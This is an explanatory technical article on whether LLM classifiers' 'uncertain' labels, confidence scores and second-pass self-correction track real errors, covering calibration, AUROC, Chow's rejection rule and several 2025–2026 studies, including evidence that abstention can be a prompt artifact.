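# "Uncertain" Labels and Self-Correction in LLM Classifiers: Do They Track and Reduce Real Errors?

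## Classifiers that can answer "uncertain" or be asked again

A classifier sorts items into a fixed set of categories. An email filter, for example, sorts messages into spam and not spam. Engineers traditionally built a classifier by training a program on thousands of examples that people had labelled. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can take on a new classification task without this task-specific training. Someone writes the rule in ordinary language, adds the text to be classified and asks for a verdict. Companies and researchers now use LLMs to moderate content, grade answers and check factual claims.

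LLM classifiers make mistakes, and people cannot check every verdict on a large platform. Two inexpensive remedies are to let the model answer "uncertain" and send those items to a person, or to ask the model to reconsider its answer. Each helps only if the model's output carries some information about where its errors are.

### From a prompt to a label

Suppose a platform has the rule "no threats of violence against a person" and a user posts "Someone should teach that referee a lesson." The prompt gives the model the rule and the post and asks it to answer "yes" if the post breaks the rule or "no" if it does not. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If "yes" gets 0.42, "no" gets 0.28 and all other tokens share the rest, rescaling the two label probabilities to sum to 1 gives "yes" a label probability of 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60, and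 the classifier outputs "yes".

One can also prompt the model to write its confidence as text, for example as a score from 1 to 10. This score may not match the label probability, and sometimes it is the only number available. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested LLM moderation on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks and recorded both numbers where possible. For gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model whose interface hides token probabilities, Hu could record only the verdict and the stated confidence.

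### The "uncertain" label and the second pass

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a moderation system with two kinds of "uncertain". The model must answer with a single digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 for inconclusive evidence and 3 for an inconclusive definition. For the referee post, the evidence is inconclusive if the verdict depends on context missing from the prompt, such as whether two friends are joking. The definition is inconclusive if the rule doesn't make clear whether "teach a lesson" counts as a threat. Bachar and colleagues propose sending the evidence cases to senior reviewers and using the definition cases to improve the written policy. On a set of 1,500 short videos, the model gave one of the two "uncertain" answers less than 5% of the time.

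Below, "flag" always means the classifier's "uncertain" output. Moderators often use the word to mean "mark as harmful", as does Hu's benchmark. A forced answer is the label that the model gives the same item when the prompt does not allow "uncertain". A flag by itself is neither right nor wrong, so an evaluator needs the forced answer to judge whether the flag was justified.

A second pass prompts the same model to reconsider its answer without new evidence about the item. For example, after the model answers "yes" to the referee post, the next message asks it to check that answer and give a final one, with the rule and the post unchanged. Whether this helps depends on how many wrong answers the model corrects (the recovery rate) and how many right answers it makes wrong (the harm rate).

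Some published methods resemble a second pass but add new evidence or another model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an LLM that grades answers, searches the web when it is uncertain, and abstains if it is still uncertain. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) have one model defend its answer against challenges from another. They compare this with Reflexion, an earlier method closer to a plain second pass, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer over several rounds. The original Reflexion uses the correct answers to detect failed attempts, but a working moderation system doesn't have those answers. Sedoc and colleagues instead used a second independent attempt and counted a round as stable only when the two attempts agreed.

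Designers can combine the remedies by asking again only about flagged items, or by flagging items when the model changes its answer. Sedoc and colleagues take the second approach, counting an answer as high-confidence only if the challenger accepts it and the defending model never revised it.

### A thousand posts and two hundred flags

Suppose the platform runs its classifier on 1,000 posts that already have reliable human labels. With "uncertain" switched off, the model must choose a label for every post, and it gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The forced error rate, the share of these forced answers that are wrong in a given group of items, is 20% for the whole set. The designer then allows "uncertain", and the model gives that label to 200 posts.

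Coverage is the share of items that the classifier answers instead of flagging, here 80%. Selective accuracy is its accuracy on the items it answers. Researchers usually report selective risk, which is one minus selective accuracy when answers are scored as right or wrong. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of classifier as two functions, one that picks a label and one that returns 1 to release the label or 0 to withhold it. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the name "selective classification" for this approach and described its central trade-off of lower coverage for higher accuracy, which the risk-coverage curve plots.

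Selective accuracy depends on which 200 posts the model flags, but coverage does not. The table compares flagging that catches half of the errors with flagging at random.

| | Flag catches half the errors | Flag falls at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts with a wrong forced answer | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Forced error rate among flagged posts | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong answers among the 800 answered posts | 100 | 160 |
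| Selective accuracy | 700/800 = 87.5% | 640/800 = 80% |
| Accuracy if each flag counts as an error | 700/1,000 = 70% | 640/1,000 = 64% |

On average, a random flag removes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so selective accuracy stays at 80%. The informative flag raises it to 87.5%.

The last row shows that, for the same model and posts, the "uncertain" label can lower or raise measured accuracy depending on how flags are scored. Counting each flag as an error lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%, while leaving the flags out raises it to 87.5%. The forced error rate among the flagged posts is more informative than either score because it shows directly whether the model withheld wrong answers or a mix of right and wrong ones.

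This arithmetic assumes that adding the "uncertain" label doesn't change the model's other 800 answers. But a third option changes the prompt, which may switch some answers from "yes" to "no." Selective accuracy then mixes the effect of the flag with the effect of the new wording. Evaluators can separate the two by comparing the answers given with and without the third option on the same unflagged posts.

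### Calibration and discrimination

A flag divides items into two groups, while a confidence score gives each item a number. Two properties make such a score useful.

Calibration is agreement between claimed confidence, or the predicted rate of a class, and the observed frequency. If a classifier reports 90% confidence on a large batch of posts, about 90% of those verdicts should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) presents as a single-number companion to a plot of accuracy against confidence. The evaluator divides the scale from 0 to 1 into M bins, sorts the N predictions into them by confidence, and computes

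ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 as the usual number of bins. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of zero.

Suppose the model's stated confidence is 0.95 on the 800 of the thousand posts it answers and 0.70 on its forced answers to the 200 it flags. Its accuracy is 0.875 on the first group and 0.50 on the second, so it is overconfident on both. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.10.

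Real gaps can be much wider. In an experiment on 142,658 online comments, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compares an LLM's probability that a comment is toxic with the share of human raters who called it toxic. Where the model gave a probability of 0.97, an average of 49% of raters called the comment toxic. Matching that share is a stricter test than matching the majority label, but a reader who took 0.97 to mean that nearly all raters agreed would be badly wrong.

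Discrimination is how well a score separates two groups, wherever the threshold is set. The groups can be the classes themselves, such as posts that do and do not break a rule, or the classifier's right and wrong answers. For a flag, the separation between right and wrong answers matters. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, if one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

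AUROC also works for a yes-or-no flag if ties count as half a win. In the table's first column, the model flags 50% of its wrong answers and 12.5% of its right ones, for an AUROC of about 0.69. The random flag has an AUROC of 0.5.

A score can have either property without the other. If the classifier gives all thousand posts a confidence of 0.80, its ECE is zero because its forced accuracy is also 80%, but the score doesn't help in choosing which posts to send to a person. Eusebi and colleagues make this point generally and add that a score can rank answers almost perfectly while being poorly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports something close to this second case across several model families, where confidence separated right from wrong answers well but still had a high ECE.

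Hu's experiments show why a model with low calibration error (ECE) may still be poor at ranking its labels by how likely they are to be right. Temperature scaling, a standard repair for overconfidence, divides the log-odds of each answer by one fitted number, which pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. It cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 for the six general-purpose models that Hu tested, all small or mid-sized open-weight systems well behind today's strongest. It changed none of their labels, and it could not change the order of the items by confidence, because dividing by a positive constant preserves order. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking but improved the least when Hu withheld the half of its labels with the lowest confidence.

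Researchers disagree about whether discrimination or calibration deserves more weight. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because models often state confidence on a distorted scale. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that a ranking is harder to interpret and less useful in deployment than calibrated scores. Discrimination probably matters more for deciding what to flag, because no correction that keeps the order of the scores can improve a poor ranking, whereas someone with labelled data can often correct poor calibration afterwards, at least in part. In the toxicity experiment, a more flexible correction than temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.33 to 0.13 on comments in their natural mix.

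Removing most errors while losing few correct answers also requires a very good ranking. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on factual question answering. In its simulation, a system with an AUROC of 0.71 must discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it must still discard about 28%. Rule-based moderation is a different task, so these figures are only a rough guide to the losses there.

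### When a flag is worth its cost

Human review costs money, so a platform should not flag every post that its classifier might get wrong. Chow's rule (1970) gives the break-even point. If a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the expected cost of answering equals the chance of error, so the classifier should abstain when that chance exceeds c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-label case for c = 0.2. Let p be the probability that the post breaks the rule. The classifier answers "yes" if p is above 0.8, answers "no" if p is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Posts at 0.88 and 0.96 both get a "yes", so a system can follow Chow's rule with crude probabilities as long as each post lands on the correct side of the two cut-offs.

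In the thousand-post example, suppose that a review counts as 0.3 of an error (c = 0.3) and that the reviewer is always right. Without flags, the total loss is 200, one for each error. The informative flag leaves 100 errors and adds 60 for its 200 reviews, for a total of 160. The random flag also adds 60 but leaves 160 errors, for a total of 220, which is worse than having no flag. A flag reduces the total only if c is below the forced error rate among the posts it flags, which is 0.5 for the informative flag and 0.2 for the random one.

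The two ways of scoring flags correspond to extreme values of c, and neither value realistically reflects the moderator time a flag takes up. Selective accuracy sets c at 0, so a classifier can raise its score by answering only the easiest posts. Counting each flag as an error sets c at 1, and Chow's rule then never abstains.

Chow's rule never abstains between two labels once c reaches 0.5, provided the probabilities are accurate, because the likelier label is wrong at most half the time. Bachar and colleagues put c at about 0.64, the ratio of reviewers' pay to the business lost to undetected errors, yet their system still sends many posts to people. This is partly because they train a separate program on labelled data to estimate the chance that the LLM is right, rather than relying on the LLM's own probabilities. For an overconfident LLM, that estimate can fall below one half. The other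 reason is their cost formula, which charges the full cost of an error for each one missed and also subtracts that cost for each one caught. Catching an error therefore improves the total by twice what the error costs, which puts the break-even chance of error at 0.32 and makes the reported savings look larger than they would under ordinary accounting.

Many platforms cannot put a price on a review. They can instead set a maximum error rate and seek the greatest coverage, or set the coverage and seek the lowest error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that both approaches lead to the same prediction strategy as the version with explicit costs.

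All of this assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The toxicity experiment shows how large the effect could be for an LLM. With c = 0.2, a reported probability of 0.97 leads to an automatic "toxic" verdict. But the human average was 0.49, so if a randomly chosen rater's verdict is the standard, the typical comment of this kind falls near the middle of the range where the classifier should abstain.

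### Three meanings of "the flag tracks error"

People who claim that a model "knows when it is unsure" may mean any of three things. These claims require different evidence, so they have separate names here.

*Separation*, which is discrimination applied to a yes-or-no signal, means that flagged items are wrong more often than the rest. The flag in the example separates because the forced error rate is 50% among flagged posts and 12.5% among answered ones. Separation justifies having people review the flagged posts first. It does not establish that the review is worth the money, since forced error rates of 25% among flagged posts and 15% among the rest would also count as separation.

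*Known rate* means that the user knows the error rate for flagged posts in advance. A moderator who knows that half of the flagged posts would otherwise get a wrong verdict can apply Chow's rule to them and plan staffing. This is calibration applied to the flag, and it can hold without separation. For example, the random flag has a predictable forced error rate of 20% but is useless. The user also needs to know the error rate among the answered posts, because no person will review those.

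*Stability* means that separation and the known rate both hold when the prompt or the data changes. If the platform expands to a new country, the next thousand posts might contain 400 forced errors. Suppose the model again flags 200 posts, and again 100 of them would be wrong. The rate among flagged posts is still 50%, as the platform expected, and flagged posts are still worse than the rest. But 300 of the 800 answered posts are now wrong, so selective accuracy has fallen from 87.5% to 62.5% while the number of flags has stayed the same.

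Changes irrelevant to the question can also disturb a model's confidence. *Calibrated?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where neither was relevant. Calibration often got worse, most of all when the added text combined homosexuality with a religion. GPT-5.1's confidence nonetheless became slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so a user who tracked only AUROC, which measures that ranking, would have missed the worse calibration. In Hu's tests on four models and three benchmarks, rewording the policy preserved each model's lean towards false alarms or misses in 11 of 12 cases, but swapping the letters attached to the two answers reversed it in four cases. These tests covered labels, not an "uncertain" option, but a threshold that suits one ordering of the options may not suit the other.

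On harder questions, answers that survive a challenge can be no more accurate than the rest. In the main experiment by Sedoc and colleagues, answers that stayed unchanged after a challenge were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the rest on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, this gap disappeared or reversed for weaker pairs of models. A reversed gap is worse than no gap because the system then withholds its better answers and releases its worse ones.

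Some designers respond by testing each item for instability. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a pipeline that classifies each post in two versions, one in plain English and one that mixes languages, and sends the post to a person whenever the two versions lead to different actions. The pipeline selects posts for review based on the classifier's behaviour, without requiring the model to report uncertainty.

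Researchers disagree about how far a model's expressed uncertainty meets these three standards. One view is that it is worth acting on, because a model's confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, even when the scores themselves are inaccurate. A more sceptical view is that the "uncertain" label is a response to the prompt, so the wording and the list of options largely determine which items the model flags. A third view, which underlies both *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), is that users can trust only a threshold fitted to labelled data, with a stated limit on the error rate among the answers the system releases.

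## The view that a model's own doubt is worth acting on

When a classifier labels the referee post "yes", it may have given "yes" a probability of 0.95 or 0.55, and the label doesn't show which. People who want platforms to act on a model's doubt argue that this difference is worth recovering. They think a prompt or the model's output probabilities can reveal which of its answers are likely to be wrong. For this to work, the model must generally be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones (separation), but its confidence need not closely match how often it is right (calibration).

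### Early experiments with self-evaluation

Much of this view goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions if the questions came in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, then asked it for the probability that this answer was correct, which they called P(True). This check has only two outcomes, like a true/false question, whereas an open question has countless possible answers, and different wordings of the same answer split the probability.

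P(True) gave encouraging results across a range of tasks, and it worked better when the model saw several of its own attempts before judging one of them. The researchers also trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any proposed answer. This ability only partly generalized to new tasks, where the predictions were less well calibrated.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to write its confidence alongside its answers to arithmetic questions. The stated levels stayed moderately well calibrated when the type of question changed. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models for a probability without this special training. On several question-answering sets, the stated numbers were usually better calibrated than the models' own token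 probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* cites the same paper for the finding that training on human feedback makes models systematically overconfident. The two findings are compatible, because a stated number can be better calibrated than a distorted token probability and still be too high.

### Three signals and what they cost

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, because it adds only a few tokens to the response and works through any API, the interface through which a program sends prompts to a hosted model. Asking for it seems to do little harm to the labels. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested adding one line that requested a confidence from 0 to 100, and accuracy changed by a median of 0.2 percentage points in the pilot tests. But models don't always provide a number, and DeepSeek V3.2 gave none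 for 55% of the items.

Label probability needs no extra text, but it does need access to the token probabilities. A label may take several tokens, so *Know When You're Wrong* first multiplies their probabilities to get a raw confidence for label y given input x:

c(y|x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model's probability for token yₜ, given the input and the tokens before it. The paper then rescales this over the allowed labels, as in the referee example:

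ĉ(y|x) = c(y|x) / Σ c(y′|x), summed over every allowed label y′

Suppose the labels are "hate speech" and "none". If the model gives "hate" a probability of 0.5 and then "speech" 0.9, the raw confidence is 0.45. If "none" has a probability of 0.15, the normalised confidence is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The remaining 0.40 of the probability went to tokens that lead to no label, such as the opening words of a sentence.

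Normalising can make a large difference. On AG News, where news articles are sorted into four topics, Gemma-3-4B's raw confidence had an AUROC of 0.427, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. Normalising raised the AUROC to 0.718. For GLM-4-9B the average AUROC hardly changed, and for Qwen3-30B on yes/no questions it fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.778. The effect probably varies because some models put more probability on tokens outside the label set, so their raw scores partly measure formatting.

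For open-ended answers, the paper asks the model whether its answer is correct and allows only "Yes" or "No". The confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which is P(True) with the same normalisation. This requires one more prompt but only a single output token.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) distinguishes the likelihood of a text from the probability that its answer is correct. The two can differ, even when the likelihood is normalised. The more immediate problem is that many providers hide token probabilities. None of the 19 APIs that Ibrahim and Zaki used returned usable ones. Anyone who classifies with a hosted frontier model will therefore usually have to rely on the model's stated confidence or on agreement across repeated samples.

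Agreement works through any API that allows some randomness in the output. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sent each prompt five times, extracted the final answer from each response and took the majority answer as the prediction. Their measure of doubt is the entropy of the five answers:

U(x) = −Σ p(a|x) log p(a|x)

where p(a|x) is the share of samples that gave answer a. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, a 4–1 split gives 0.50 and a 3–2 split gives 0.67. A yes/no classifier sampled five times can produce only these three values, and the platform pays for five responses to get them.

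Across 130 prompts and four models, all now old, this signal's AUROC ranged from 0.64 (GPT-4o) to 0.80 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). It was highest, at 0.963, on prompts with formatting constraints, but there the program that extracted the "answer" recorded whether the response obeyed the constraint, so the signal already contained the result of a correctness check. On multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification, the AUROC was 0.656. Repeated sampling also can't flag a mistake that the model makes all five times, because the matching answers make the model look certain.

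The three signals can disagree about the same item. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that well-calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee well-calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.54 between GPT-4o mini's stated confidence and its token probabilities on factual questions. The two were about equally well calibrated, and rewording the request or changing the scale made little difference to either.

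### How well confidence ranks answers

*Know When You're Wrong* gives its most direct evidence that confidence separates correct answers from errors in tests of five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. The average AUROC per model ranged from 0.749 to 0.810. On the four classification benchmarks, where the signal was the label probability, individual results ranged from 0.683 to 0.857. All these results are well above the 0.5 expected from chance, but none is near the level at which a platform could remove most errors and lose few correct answers.

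In one experiment in the paper, Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions from memory and looked up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Looking up documents for every question raised accuracy by 17.8 percentage points. Looking them up only for the 25% of questions where confidence was below 0.1 raised it by 9.1 points, about twice what a random quarter of the questions should yield.

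In the same experiment, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of lookups only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. A designer who wanted to review 15% or 60% of the items could not have done so with any threshold in that range.

The paper attributes this crowding at the extremes to reinforcement learning, which keeps raising the probability of any output that earns slightly more reward, whereas ordinary training on examples pushes probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. The experiments support only part of this account. Further training on examples raised Qwen3-4B's average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. Further reinforcement learning left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809 and lowered ECE to 0.135, so neither measure got worse, although the paper's abstract reports that they did. The starting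 model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not show what the first round had done. The improvement from further training on examples also relied on correct answers for the same tasks, which a platform with a new policy may not have.

### Frontier models on classification tasks

These models are small and well behind the current frontier. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes modern LLMs as overconfident, which is still generally true, but there are now important exceptions. Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 LLMs on 18 social science tasks, such as detecting stance, hate speech, politeness and misinformation, with 7,977 items in all. They used three tasks as a pilot and based their main results on the other 15. The table gives medians over those 15 tasks for six of the models.

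| Model | ECE of stated confidence | Share of items with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

Fable 5.1 rarely stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, and when it did, the label was nearly always right. Luna routinely stated confidence that high, and more than a third of those labels were wrong. Weak classification doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best classifier by the study's main measure and was still clearly overconfident. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the old generalisation that LLMs can't state trustworthy confidence in words no longer holds uniformly. That is fair, but the exceptions are three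 models from one company, and their lead over the rest narrows when the researchers form the confidence bins differently.

Some of these models ranked their answers well despite poor calibration. The study also plots accuracy against coverage as the least confident items are removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest area under that curve, at 0.801, despite an ECE of 0.233. Opus 5 had 0.783. The area depends partly on a model's overall accuracy, so it is not a pure measure of ranking. Still, it suggests that a platform could do well by reviewing the items Gemini is least confident about, even though its confidence scores are inaccurate.

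The researchers also used a cheaper model's confidence to decide when to use a more expensive one. The cheaper model, Jev, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each label on a permitted list instead of writing text. They kept Jev's label when its confidence was at least 0.8 and passed the other items to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This combination had a median accuracy of 0.674 at 56% of Gemini's cost, compared with 0.678 for Gemini alone and 0.610 for Jev alone. The exception was a task on empathy in peer-support conversations, which a user could not have identified from the scores alone. Jev had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 78% of those items and got 62% of them wrong.

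*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of stated confidence. It gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been at a particular place, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. It scored stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Within a model generation the larger model always scored better, but newer models did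 not always beat older ones. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't by itself measure how well a model judges its errors.

Together, these results make a reasonable case for acting on some models' doubt, but they don't support a general rule about LLMs. A user who switched from Fable 5.1 to Luna and kept the same cut-off would release far more errors.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

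A confidence score leaves the decision to someone else. Zong and colleagues tested whether a prompt can get the model to make the decision well by itself. Their main test used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. Their I-CALM prompt has three parts:

- It asks for a confidence between 0 and 1.
- It announces a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know".
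- It lists five principles, among them telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

The points exist only in the prompt, and the model is not trained on them. When the model abstains, it must also give its best guess, which serves as the forced answer. The table compares four approaches for the model that the paper calls GPT-5 mini (an appendix gives its technical name as GPT-5.5, without explanation).

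| Approach | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 5% | 99% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 47% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 64% | 81% |

The error rate fell from 53% to 36% because the model answered fewer questions, not because it knew more. The published rates imply that its forced answers were wrong about 55% of the time over the whole set under both the plain prompt and I-CALM. Zong and colleagues accept this and present the prompt as a way of selecting answers, not of improving them.

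But withholding the same number of answers at random would have left the error rate at about 55%. For every 1,000 questions, I-CALM withheld about 436 answers, of which roughly 350 were wrong and 86 right. The forced error rate was therefore about 80% on the questions where it withheld an answer and 35.5% on the rest. As a predictor of errors, withholding had an AUROC of about 0.72.

Zong and colleagues argue that lower coverage is not bad in itself. They regard targeted abstention as desirable and count abstention as a failure only when it withholds right and wrong answers alike. This is too generous if nobody else answers the withheld questions. The 86 withheld right answers are a loss to the people who asked, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on how harmful an abstention is relative to an error. Simply permitting "I don't know" produced the lowest error rate in the table, but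 it discarded more than half of the right answers, and with Llama-3-8B it cut coverage to 0.2%.

I-CALM's extra instructions compare less well at equal coverage, where the simpler method of asking GPT-5 mini for a confidence score and releasing only its highest-scoring answers left fewer errors. The paper's reported 28.7% improvement in abstention quality is an average of the relative changes for three models. Most of it comes from Llama-3-8B, the oldest and weakest of the three, which gained 78%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 16%, and GPT-5 mini lost about 8%.

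The model also did not follow the announced scores. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 70%, which corresponds to Chow's rule with c = 0.3. A model that applied this rule with accurate probabilities would have an error rate below 30% among its answers, but GPT-5 mini's was 35.5%. In a separate test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so that answering made sense only with near certainty. The error rate among answers stayed at about 42%. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points and left the reward for a right answer at 1, the model should have stopped answering altogether, but it still gave 68% of its right answers. GPT-5 mini's confidence was informative, but the model was poor at using it to decide whether to answer.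 This favours applying a cut-off outside the model, although choosing one for a target error rate requires labelled data.

The signal was also weaker on a harder set of questions, SimpleQA-Verified. GPT-5 mini with I-CALM answered 74% of them, a larger share than on PopQA, but was wrong far more often. Its error rate among answered questions was 87.1%, compared with 87.3% for the plain prompt, and a cut-off on stated confidence lowered the rate only to 84.6%. All three question sets in the study ask for short factual answers, so the effects may differ in size when a model applies a moderation policy.

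### The parallel case for asking again

If a model has information about its own errors, it might also use that information to correct them. Two methods from 2023 made this idea popular. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had one model write a draft, comment on it and revise it using the comments, repeating as needed, with no additional training or second model. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues had a model write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and keep the note in its context for the next attempt.

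The rationale is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Solving an equation may take many steps, while substituting the solution back in takes one. Someone writing a summary that must meet ten requirements has to keep them all in mind at once, but a reader can check the draft against them one at a time. A model produces its answer token by token and cannot delete an early mistake as a writer can, but a second pass lets it review the complete answer.

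This argument is weaker for classification. The label "yes" contains no steps to retrace, and checking whether "yes" is right for the referee post is the same task as choosing between "yes" and "no". A second pass could still help if the first was hasty, for example if the model overlooked the words "against a person" in the rule or answered without working through a long policy. *Know When You're Wrong* makes the same distinction, using a self-check only for open-ended answers and reading the label probability directly in classification.

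A check also does not have to change the answer. P(True), for example, is a second pass that returns only a probability. If this check is wrong, it may send a correct answer to a reviewer, but it cannot replace that answer with a wrong one.

The value of a second pass that can change labels depends on the share of the answers it reviews that are wrong. In the thousand-post example, 800 forced answers are right and 200 are wrong. If the model corrects 20% of the wrong answers (the recovery rate) and spoils 5% of the right ones (the harm rate), it gains 40 correct labels and loses 40. Accuracy improves only if the recovery rate is more than four times the harm rate. Among the 200 flagged posts, where half of the forced answers are wrong, the recovery rate only has to be higher than the harm rate. A flag that separates right from wrong answers therefore makes a second pass easier to justify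 on the flagged items, provided that the model can still judge them better than chance on the second pass.

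## The view that the "uncertain" label is a response to the prompt

Sceptics argue that the prompt often produces the model's doubt, whereas the case for acting on that doubt assumes it existed beforehand. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" to the referee post when the only options are "yes" and "no", answers "uncertain" when the prompt adds that option, and changes its "yes" to "no" when someone asks "Are you sure?" The post and the rule are the same each time. On this view, the three outputs reflect the wording of the prompts more than the difficulty of judging the post.

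Sceptics can accept that flags fall on harder items more often than on easy ones. The flags could still depend so much on the prompt's wording that a platform can't predict how many posts its reviewers will receive, or what share of those posts the model would have got wrong. Sceptics therefore mainly dispute the known rate and stability, and only those who hold an extreme version of the view deny separation.

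### Adding "Unknown" to questions that have an answer

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence for this view and calls the effect "Abstention Inflation". A 2026 revision reports ten experiments, mostly on the lightweight models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

Each of the main questions gave the model a set of facts and a conclusion, and the model had to decide whether the conclusion was true or false. Half of the 1,000 questions came from FLD, which consists of artificial logic puzzles that take 1 to 20 steps to solve. The other half came from FOLIO, in which people wrote the premises in ordinary language. The first experiment offered only "True" and "False" as answers. The second added "Unknown" (or "Uncertain", for FOLIO), which was always wrong because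 every question had a definite answer.

| Model and question set | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with the third option | Share of "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
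| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models answered "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Some fall was inevitable once the models used this option, because the score counts each "Unknown" as an error. It is more surprising that they used it so often on questions they could mostly answer.

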